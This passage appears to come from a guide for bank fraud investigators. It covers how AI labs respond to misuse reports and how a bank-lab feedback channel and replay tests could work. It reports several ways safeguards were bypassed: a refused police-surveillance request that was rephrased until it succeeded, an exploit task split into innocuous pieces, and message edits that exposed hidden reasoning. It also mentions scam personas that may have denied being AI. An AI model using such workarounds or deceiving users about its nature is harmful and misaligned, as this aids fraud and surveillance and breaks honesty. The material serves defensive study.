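The labs also seldom disclose how long a scam ran before they caught it. The hacking cases sometimes contain a clue, such as the nine-month duration of the Chinese campaign in Vietnam, but the fraud cases give no comparable figure. A bank knows when the first victim paid. If it supplied that date and the lab published the date of the ban, anyone could work out the delay.

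The source of the lead is the easiest of these gaps to fill, because the lab already knows it. Crediting "a European bank" would be enough to show other banks that writing to a lab can work, without identifying the bank. The investigator could make this more likely by saying in her report how the lab may credit her employer.

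## Tracing whether reports change safeguards, training or policy

Labs usually end a published case by describing what they did about it. These descriptions are the best public evidence the bank's investigator has of whether her report could change how a model behaves or would only get some accounts closed. But they are often vague. "We used what we learned to improve our safeguards" could mean that the lab retrained a model or that it added one line to a filter.

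### How much an outsider can check

| Kind of evidence | What the lab discloses | How it might read in Daniel's case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | That it learned something | "Our findings help us improve our safeguards." |
| Named change | A particular classifier, rule, product feature or test | "We have launched a classifier for investment scams." |
| Dated change tied to a case | What changed, when, and which case prompted it | "On 3 August, because of the gold-trading case, we began to flag requests for scripts that get customers past a bank's checks." |
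| Measured effect | What happened afterwards, compared with before | "Scam groups now last 9 days on our service before we ban them, down from 31." |

The scale grades disclosure, so a lab that keeps a good classifier secret will score badly. It makes sense to keep the details of how a classifier works secret, because scammers could use them to get around it. It is harder to justify withholding when the lab introduced the classifier or whether it helped.

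Even a measured effect can be misleading. If a lab detects fewer scams after a change, the scammers may have left or learned to avoid detection.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did about their cases

In the introduction to its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence where appropriate. This general statement covers more than 40 groups. The chapters and individual cases are more specific, and the remedies vary widely by type of harm. The last row of the table adds OpenAI's Cambodian scam case from July 2026.

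| Harm | Groups described | Most specific remedies beyond bans and sharing | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | Monitoring for the same attackers or related activity, in two cases | General promise |
| Influence operations | 9 | Detections based on how an operation behaved, in five cases | Named change |
| Surveillance | 10 | New or improved detections in five cases; findings going into model training in one | Named change |
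| Conventional weapons | 6 | New classifiers and new tests of what models can do | Named change |
| Biology | 5 | Findings added to safeguards; an argument for trusted-user programmes | General promise |
| Scams | 1 | None | General promise |
| Illicit distillation | 7 | Stronger classifiers, identity checks and changes to how Claude's reasoning is protected | Dated change, tied to a technique |
| Scams (OpenAI) | 1 | Unspecified steps to stop the group from returning | General promise |

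The scam case in Anthropic's report is the dating-app network. Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio and its employees and shared its findings with other companies. It says its broader measures against account abuse often catch accounts like these, because most of them came through Chinese proxy networks. Anthropic doesn't name a new classifier, rule or training change aimed at the deception itself.

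There is only one scam case, so one more sentence from Anthropic would have changed the row. The promise in the introduction also covers this case, so Anthropic may have done more than it lists.

OpenAI is no more specific about the Cambodian network, although a change to the model seems like a good way to address part of that case. The scammers used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. A reviewer can recognise a forged passport, unlike a scammer's translated love letter, without knowing anything about the person who asked for it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed how its image tools respond to such requests.

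### Detections that work like longer bans

Some of the detections in the table may be narrower than they sound. Anthropic often describes them as based on an actor's "behavioral signature", and a signature can be peculiar to one group. In Bangladesh, a man who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. His software always asked for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. A rule that looks for this pattern would probably find another account he opened, but it wouldn't find a different operator whose software asked for ten headlines.

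Applied to Daniel's group, a detection of this kind would be like a ban that still works after a change of email address. That would be useful because scam centres tend to come back, but it would do nothing about a second compound with a different script.

Two of the nine influence cases began with leads from outside Anthropic. Investigators at INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner told Anthropic about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to suspicious activity in Kenya. In both cases Anthropic banned the accounts and built detections. An outside report can therefore lead to more than a ban, but Anthropic also took both steps in three of the other seven cases, and two examples are too few to show that outside leads produce better remedies.

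### The case that reached model training

GTG-14021 is the only case in which Anthropic says it is incorporating its findings into model training. The case covers three linked operations in which users connected to Chinese municipal police and state security bodies used Claude to help with "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

Anthropic describes two ways its safeguards failed. In one operation, Claude refused to produce a weekly stability report. The user tried again with different prompts and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews or monitoring their movements. In another operation, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents across many sessions without any intervention, then turned the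 workflow into a manual for staff.

Anthropic says it is "incorporating these findings" into new safeguards and into training. This links a kind of remedy to a specific case, which Anthropic does not do for any scam. But the work was unfinished when Anthropic published the report, which gives no date and doesn't describe what the retrained model should do differently. Anthropic could show the effect by testing how often Claude refuses similar requests before and after the change, including when the user persists.

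The case is well suited to training because the failure is visible in the conversation. Claude should clearly refuse a request to pick out citizens for police control, and it had already refused once. Trainers can take the point where it gave in and teach the model to keep refusing. They have no equivalent point to use when Daniel's group asks for a translation of an affectionate message, because an honest person could send the same request and should get help.

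Still, the dating apps produced some conversations that trainers could use, such as the few in which the model recognised the harm but stayed in persona. Another question is what Claude told users who suspected they were talking to a bot. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the business using it instructs otherwise. The studio's instructions conflicted with this rule, and its apps tracked suspicious users, so some of them may well have asked.

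A trainer could mark a false answer to that question as a failure without knowing about the coin shop or the adverts. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or whether it changed Claude's training in response.

### Classifiers, tests and trusted users

Anthropic names two changes in the chapter on conventional weapons. It had recently launched classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, had developed tests of how well models can find people from fragments of information and engineer weapons such as drones that strike moving targets. Anthropic doesn't connect either change to a specific one of its six weapons cases.

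In one of those cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers and write requests for quotes, apparently to get goods to Russian defence customers despite European trade controls. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane. Fraud is hard to detect for the same reason. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for new ones.

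The most precise remedies are against illicit distillation, the covert copying of a model. Some attackers edited the messages before Claude's encrypted reasoning to make the model reveal that reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits. An outsider can identify the technique, the fix and the release that contained the fix.

Commercial interest may have helped here too, but engineers can also reproduce and fix this kind of flaw, which they can't do with a romance scam.

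Anthropic also describes two cases that show some of what its safeguards achieved, although neither is a before-and-after measurement. Staff at the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones.

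In both cases the safeguards pushed the user towards less protected alternatives. That is useful in biology, where a weaker model gives less help. It would do much less against Daniel's group, because even a fairly weak model can translate messages like "I thought of you at breakfast".

The biology chapter contains an argument that could apply to fraud. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, and Anthropic's classifier allowed most of the work because it was designed to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons. The same compound might become a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such cases, so the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

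A scammer's translations are just as ambiguous, but the same remedy is harder to apply. Relatively few scientists need advanced help with toxins, and most of them have an employer who can vouch for them. Anyone might want help with a love letter, and few would accept an identity check to get it.

A check makes more sense for a business that wants to run thousands of romantic personas through an API. Anthropic can already require identity verification from accounts that show signs of reselling or operating from unsupported countries. It could also ask companion apps for their adverts and store listings, which would have exposed the contradiction in the dating-app case.

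### Can evidence of fraud delay a release?

A lab's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and the protections it needs before releasing a model that has them. The versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had in force in late 2025 did not list fraud among the risks that could delay a release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that could do AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even $200 billion is about 200 times the FBI's latest annual figure for romance-scam losses.

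Google came closest when it added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A model that could persuade large numbers of people to hand over their savings might qualify. But Google was concerned with harm on a severe scale, and a bank would have trouble showing that one model had caused it.

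All three companies revise these documents, so a bank should read the current version before relying on this. Fraud can also affect a launch in ways the frameworks don't cover. Anthropic tested for spam before it released its computer-use tool, and the tests led to new detection and enforcement, though Anthropic doesn't say that they delayed the release.

System cards, the documents that labs publish with new models, could show whether a model had become harder to use for scams. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gave a score for how safely the model handled "illicit/nonviolent" requests. This category is broad enough to include fraud, but OpenAI didn't give a separate score for scams. A useful test for romance scams would also have to run for many messages. It would need to include honest couples too, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss romance.

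Usage policies provide a better example of observed misuse leading to a change. When Anthropic announced a new version in August 2025, it cited its threat report from March that year and added rules against compromising computers and networks, but this change concerned hacking rather than fraud. OpenAI said it rewrote its own policies that October to have one set of rules for all its products. That explanation doesn't show whether its investigators' findings played a part.

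### A warning that didn't meet the threshold

The public record of a violence case shows in unusual detail how OpenAI handled a finding. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June and banned it without referring it to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

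Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

OpenAI staff apparently disagreed about whether to alert the police. About a dozen employees discussed it before management decided not to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

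The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. Thirty complaints filed in September allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part.

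British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, claiming that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The shooter's chats would help show how clear the warning was, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that people at OpenAI reviewed the account, considered a referral and chose a ban instead. It doesn't establish whether anyone was overruled, or by whom.

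OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral, and that the company would report the same account if it found it now. She dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so at least part of the change probably came before the attack.

Other steps clearly came afterwards. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. That April, it published its approach in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In October, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and be able to end conversations that keep returning to violence.

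These changes have known dates, and O'Leary's letter ties several of them to a case, but their effect is harder to judge. OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the authorities from July to September 2026, but it didn't publish a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many referrals led to charges, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports in support. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a report every six months on violence and "other community safety issues", starting in early 2027. These reports could cover fraud, but OpenAI hasn't said that they will.

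For now, the company decides what outsiders can see. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them.

The bank's report should go to the same Intelligence and Investigations team. The team may agree with the report and still be unable to do what the bank wants, because the company's referral policy sets a threshold of imminent harm to people. The loss of the teacher's savings is unlikely to meet it.

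Labs also don't face the pressure over fraud that OpenAI faced after Tumbler Ridge, when Canadian ministers called it to a meeting within weeks and survivors and families sued. Scam victims are spread across many banks and countries, and most never report their losses.

### Why a fraud finding may stop at a ban

The simplest explanation is that single messages look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of one Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when he split the work into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions. Daniel's group doesn't have to split anything up, because a courtship already consists of small, ordinary messages.

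This explains why a finding about Daniel might not reach model training, but not fully why there is no named detection. Many of the tweets and articles in the influence cases would also have looked ordinary one at a time, yet Anthropic built detections for five of those operations by looking at how the accounts behaved as a whole.

A second explanation is that retraining a model to refuse scammers can make it refuse honest users too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people a month ask a model for help with affectionate messages, and 10,000 of them are scammers. If retraining made the model refuse 30% of the scammers and 0.5% of everyone else, it would turn away 3,000 scammers and about 50,000 honest people, or nearly 17 for every scammer. Many of the scammers would rephrase the request or try another company's model.

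A lab can refuse more requests for a forged passport, or for a script that helps a caller get a victim past a bank's questions, because few honest users ask for these.

Labs also prioritize catastrophic risks, and it is reasonable to spend more effort on a possible pandemic than on a scam. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It hasn't described a similar search for romance scams.

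How much this priority sets back other work depends on how many people are left to do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. If staff are short of time, a well-documented fraud report might lead only to account closures, because closing accounts is quick and building a new classifier takes much longer.

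Finally, a lab may have no conversations to search, because some business customers have agreements under which it keeps no record of their prompts and answers. The platform that served virologists in one of Anthropic's biology cases used such an arrangement to hide its content. If a scam group did the same, the lab would have no records to search for the bank's exact wording.

Even when a lab has the text, it may not be able to train on it, because OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that by default they won't train general models on their data. But labs can instead write artificial conversations that follow the same method, a use the Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to for the information they share.

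None of these explanations accounts for every gap. Harmless-looking messages and the burden on honest users are good reasons not to retrain a model on Daniel's translations, but they hardly explain the silence about forged passports or about personas that may have denied being AI. A shortage of time or a decision to leave such details out of the report seems a more likely reason for that silence.

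### The case for dealing with accounts

A lab's fraud staff could argue that bans are the right remedy and that people who ask for changes to the model misunderstand the problem. Daniel can be told apart from a shy man with poor English mostly by information about the account: forty conversations at once, a stolen card, a login shared with other banned users, a report from a bank. The model has little of this information when it translates a sentence. An investigator who has all of it can close the account without affecting anyone else.

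Bans are also quick to impose and easy to reverse. A lab can close Daniel's accounts the same afternoon and restore any it closed by mistake, whereas a change in training may have to wait for the next model and could make that model worse at ordinary translation. Anthropic's reasoning about toxins supports this view. If a classifier can't identify intent, it makes sense to look at who the customer is.

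The weakness of the argument is that banned users can easily switch to new accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the police had released the attacker's name. Labs also can't ban a scammer until they notice the scam, and by then people like the teacher may have paid.

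Labs can also act against linked accounts together rather than only one at a time. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a set of proxy accounts used for distillation so that it can act against all of them, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious customers. The same approach would suit a scam compound, which has to keep dozens of workers supplied with accounts. A bank could help by reporting which stolen cards paid for chatbot subscriptions.

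This would leave a few requests where the output itself is the problem, such as the forged passports and the coaching script. The bank has good grounds to ask the lab to change the model for those, but for the translations it would do better to ask how long the lab takes to find the group's next set of accounts.

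## Setting up a feedback channel and testing whether it works

To find out how long a lab takes to catch Daniel's group a second time, the bank needs a contact at the lab, and the lab needs to have kept a record. A bank and a lab could arrange this between themselves, with a few pages of rules and one or two people on each side.

The lab and the team reporting to it should first agree that the channel is for learning. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US sectors, including aviation, cybersecurity and healthcare. Few of the systems are used for both learning and punishment, since people report less freely when they expect penalties. A bank that wants the lab to compensate its customers should pursue that through its lawyers rather than through the channel.

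### How aviation learns from its near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. United had shared the lesson only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, exists to spread such warnings further.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides funding but does not handle the reports. To protect the system's independence, NASA itself pays for the director (NASA, 2017).

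Two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can judge whether a confusing chart is a nuisance or a danger. They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. Then they return the name section of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* recorded no breach of confidentiality in more than 30 years.

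Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days.

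NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends an alert to an organisation that can. After an alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another alert, an FAA office confirmed that two charts were inconsistent and gave a date for the correction. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports and a database that anyone can search. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports.

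The railways copied this model with much less success. NASA runs their system too, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join more readily, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

A fraud channel also can't copy NASA's confidentiality rules. NASA can destroy a report because it needs only the lesson, not the pilot's name, but a lab needs the exact messages and phone numbers to find the scammers' accounts. Only the bank's anonymised description of the scheme can be shared as freely as NASA's records.

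The bank should study near misses, as aviation does. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. For the bank, a near miss is a call in which the customer became suspicious and hung up on the "compliance officer". The fraud team may never hear about that call because the customer lost nothing, but the customer may remember the script better than someone who paid in a panic.

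### Name someone at each end

The bank and the lab should each name an investigator and a deputy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it if nobody is assigned to receive it or act on it.

Unlike a named contact, a shared mailbox still works after somebody resigns. With a central desk, people don't have to know which organization should receive their report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and passes them to the right agency. A similar desk would suit a bank that can't tell whose chatbot the scammers used.

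*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool for AI flaws, an open-source form that can send one report to several AI developers and incident databases. The form also accepts incidents, so the investigator could use it for the teacher's case. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this does not guarantee that a fraud specialist will read the reports. The best arrangement may be a shared mailbox where a named person has to deal with every report.

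If the lab asks for a link to the offending chatbot answer, the report has probably gone to content moderators. It is also a bad sign if someone new asks questions the bank answered a month ago.

### Keep the form short

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 ways of reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for a database run by the research organisation MITRE. People who file reports wanted fewer questions, while people who receive them wanted more. FLARE-AI has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

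A fraud form could also manage with six:

1. Why the bank suspects AI.
2. Exact wording, with times.
3. Indicators, with dates and who controls them.
4. How the scheme works.
5. Number of victims and losses, with the source of each figure.
6. What the lab may keep or share.

A longer form would save the lab some follow-up questions. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model version and whether someone had used the website or an API. A bank can't see either from a victim's phone, so the form should let the bank answer "unknown".

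If the form is too long, people will write "see attached" in many of the boxes or stop sending reports. The lab should add a question to the form when it has to ask every sender for the same missing information.

Even a good form doesn't teach people what to write. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* that only 32–65% of hospital incident reports give useful insight into the conditions that led to the problem. At a Los Angeles hospital, they had nurses choose one type of medication error, showed them typical and improved reports, and asked them to report that error for three months. The nurses liked the approach, but a randomised trial of whether it works was still under way.

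A bank and a lab could apply the idea by choosing one part of a scam, such as the coaching call, and collecting every example of it for three months. This would give them many versions of the same script, which is more useful for building a classifier than a single example of each of many scripts.

### Decide which cases come first

Severity levels tell the lab's staff what to read first. These are invented:

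| Level | Example | First reply |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A victim is still talking to the scammers and may pay again | Same day |
| High | Many victims, or the model wrote something it should have refused | 2 working days |
| Standard | One finished case with text the lab can search for | 5 working days |
| For information | A near miss, or a small variation on a known script | Next monthly meeting |

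Longpre and colleagues rate harm to individuals and harm to society separately, because a problem that seems minor for each person can be serious at scale. A scam that takes £5 from each of a million people, for example, takes £5 million in total. Losing £41,000 was a disaster for the teacher but a tiny part of national fraud losses. A single score would hide either the harm to the individual or the harm to society.

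Some teams may prefer to take cases in the order they arrive, which avoids arguments about priority and gives senders no reason to exaggerate. That works for ten reports a month but not for a thousand. If the bank marks nine reports in ten as high priority, the levels no longer help the lab decide which to handle first, so the lab should set the final level itself and tell the bank why.

### Set deadlines for replies, not for answers

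The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if it leaves no time to finish the analysis. This applies to a lab's replies too. Staff can confirm within two days that they have read a report, but may need months to map a network of accounts.

The lab could therefore promise confirmation from a person within a time set by the severity level, the result of its search within ten working days, and, within 60 days, an account of what it did. If it hasn't finished by then, it can give a new date.

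The argument against any deadline is that staff will send empty messages to meet it. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, reports that some staff complained of generic replies, such as "we are recruiting", that didn't address their concern. A feedback channel fails in the same way if it meets every deadline but the bank learns nothing from the replies.

### Give trainers and evaluators something they can use

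An investigator at the lab can ban accounts without asking another team, but changing the model requires people who may never have seen a fraud case. The bank's description of the method can help them because it resembles something they already write.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains how the company tests long conversations. Policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user, and Anthropic grades the conversation against rules for that type of harm. Daniel's case would fit this format easily. The persona is a worker in a scam compound, the goal is a release fee, and the tactics are to start with translations and ask for the coaching script later.

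Anthropic already updates such tests as threats change. In June 2026, it reported that it had revised its surveillance tests for this reason. In September, it introduced tests for influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations per scenario.

For fraud, the lab could hold a monthly meeting of an investigator, the fraud policy analyst, and one person each from training and evaluation. For each serious case, they would decide whether to add a test, build a detection, change a rule, change the model, or do nothing, and they would record the reason.

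The lab can protect trainers from most of the stream of near-identical scams by discussing a method only after it has appeared in, say, three cases, though leaving everything to the investigators would be simpler. If nobody from training attends the meetings, or every entry in the minutes reads "accounts banned", the feedback channel isn't working.

### Tell the sender what changed

Hospital incident reporting shows what happens without this step. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 staff who had filed reports described shortcomings in how their hospitals handled them. Their most common complaint, in 19 of 65 comments, was that reporting rarely led to concrete change. Another 12 mentioned a lack of feedback.

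A useful reply to the bank might read like this (the details are invented):

> Two of your indicators and one message matched. We closed nine accounts on 12 June. Our current model wrote a coaching script in six out of ten attempts, so we have added that request to our tests. We have not changed the model yet and will write again by 1 September. Exact messages helped us most. We could not use the bank account numbers.

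The bank now knows what to send next time and that it should ask about the model in September. A reply of "nothing matched" would also be useful if the lab said what it had searched for.

A newsletter would be cheaper than individual replies, reach more banks and reveal less about any one investigation. But *Incident reporting systems* reports that staff at one hospital found its newsletter, "Closing the Loop", too general and wanted to know about their own reports. Labs could send both a newsletter and individual replies. If the replies aren't useful, the bank's most active investigators will gradually stop sending reports.

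### Five measures of the channel

Suppose the bank sends 40 leads in a quarter, 30 of which contain something the lab can search for. Twelve match accounts. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads matched to accounts | Matched leads ÷ leads with something to search for | 12 of 30 (40%) | The bank may send only easy cases |
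| Days to first reply | Median time until a person replies | 3 days | A quick reply may be empty |
| Days to a remedy | Share of matched leads with a remedy within 30 days | 9 of 12 (75%) | A quick ban counts as much as a slow classifier |
| More than a ban | Leads that led to any wider remedy ÷ all leads | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | A small rule change counts as much as retraining |
| Return of the scheme | Matched schemes seen again within 90 days | 5 of 12: three on this model, two on another | Nobody may have noticed the others |

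Automatic receipts don't count as a first reply. For remedies, the share completed within 30 days is a safer measure than the average completion time, because the average leaves out cases the lab never finishes. The "More than a ban" measure covers all 40 leads because a report that matches no account can still lead to a new test.

Whether a scheme returns is the hardest measure to calculate and probably the most important. The bank and the lab have to recognise it by its method, since the group behind it will have new domains and names. They also need other labs to tell them when the scheme's script turns up on those labs' models.

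None of these figures shows how common fraud is. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference page, advises caution with statistics based only on the number of ASRS reports. Similarly, if the bank's leads double to 80, fraud may have doubled or the bank may have told more staff about the channel.

Both sides should keep their own records, and they could publish the totals without identifying anyone, as Lantern does for child safety.

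### Replaying old cases on a new model

The five measures don't show whether a change to the model made it less useful to scammers. The lab can test this by replaying closed cases:

1. Choose cases in which the output itself was the problem, such as coaching scripts and fake letters from regulators. Leave out affectionate translations, because the model should still write those.
2. Set some of these cases aside before anyone starts to change the model, and write 100 prompts from them. The people making the change must not see these prompts, or they could teach the model to refuse this particular list.
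3. Run the prompts on the model before and after the change, with the same settings.
4. Have people judge whether each answer would help a scammer, without knowing which version wrote it. Decide in advance whether partial help counts.
5. Do the same with 100 honest prompts, and count refusals.

The honest prompts should resemble the scam prompts as closely as possible. They might come from a bank trainer who wants a sample coaching call for a fraud-awareness course, a novelist writing about a con man, or a victim who wants to know what a "release fee" is.

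| | Before | After | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam prompts the model assists with | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | Down 30 points | 17 to 43 |
| Honest prompts the model refuses | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 | Up 7 points | 1 to 13 |

These results are invented, but the intervals follow from them. For the scam prompts:

*0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ± 0.13*

The change almost certainly helped, but the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 points. The formula treats the two runs as separate samples. Because the lab used the same prompts in both runs, it can compare the results prompt by prompt, which usually narrows the interval. If the model stopped assisting with 34 prompts and started assisting with 4, the interval would be about 19 to 41 points.

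The interval can be much wider than the table shows if many prompts come from the same case, because their answers will tend to agree. Suppose the 100 prompts come from ten cases, with ten versions of each. If answers within a case have a correlation of 0.3, the prompts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval grows to about 5 to 55. The lab would learn more from one prompt from each of 100 cases, which is another reason to include more banks in the channel.

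The added refusals could matter more than the drop in assistance, because honest users far outnumber scammers. In this example, the lab should look at the seven extra refusals before releasing the change. If they all involve bank trainers, the lab may be able to fix the problem by adding similar examples to the training data.

Even if the model refuses none of 100 honest prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of honest but sensitive requests on claude.ai, with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. A margin that small probably requires tens of thousands of answers.

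Anthropic's results are also a reason to test every route that scammers use. The model gave harmless answers to 99.5% of harmful requests on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, and to 94.7% through the API without a system prompt. Both figures exclude the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so a lab should run the replay test with and without its classifiers.

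### What the replay test misses

Daniel's group may never send a prompt that looks like one of the 100 scam prompts in the test. It can spread harmless-looking requests over several weeks, conversations and accounts, so the model could refuse all 100 test prompts and still help with every one of the group's requests.

Contracted testers at Trajectory Labs tried to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing the model the target or their overall aim. Four of the ten sessions ended with a working attack. In three, a weaker model assembled the attack from what Fable 5.1 had written, and in the fourth, the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own.

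To cover long schemes, a lab would have to act out a whole case. Its staff could play Daniel's group from several test accounts over three weeks, with the usual monitoring on, and record when it first flagged them. A flag on the second day might come before a real victim's first deposit, but by the time the group asked for a release fee, most of the money would already be lost. The staff should also act out a few honest long-distance relationships to see whether the monitoring flags those too.

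A single lab's test is even weaker evidence about scammers who switch models. If another company's model assists with 75 of the same 100 prompts, the group can switch to it in an afternoon. If the bank agrees, the lab could share the prompts with other labs so they can test their own models. This won't stop groups that run open models on their own computers.

The bank can help detect such a move by continuing to record what its customers hear. If coaching calls are just as common six months after the change, and the bank hasn't altered how it collects reports, the group has probably found another way to write the script. The bank should then send the new wording to the other labs as well.
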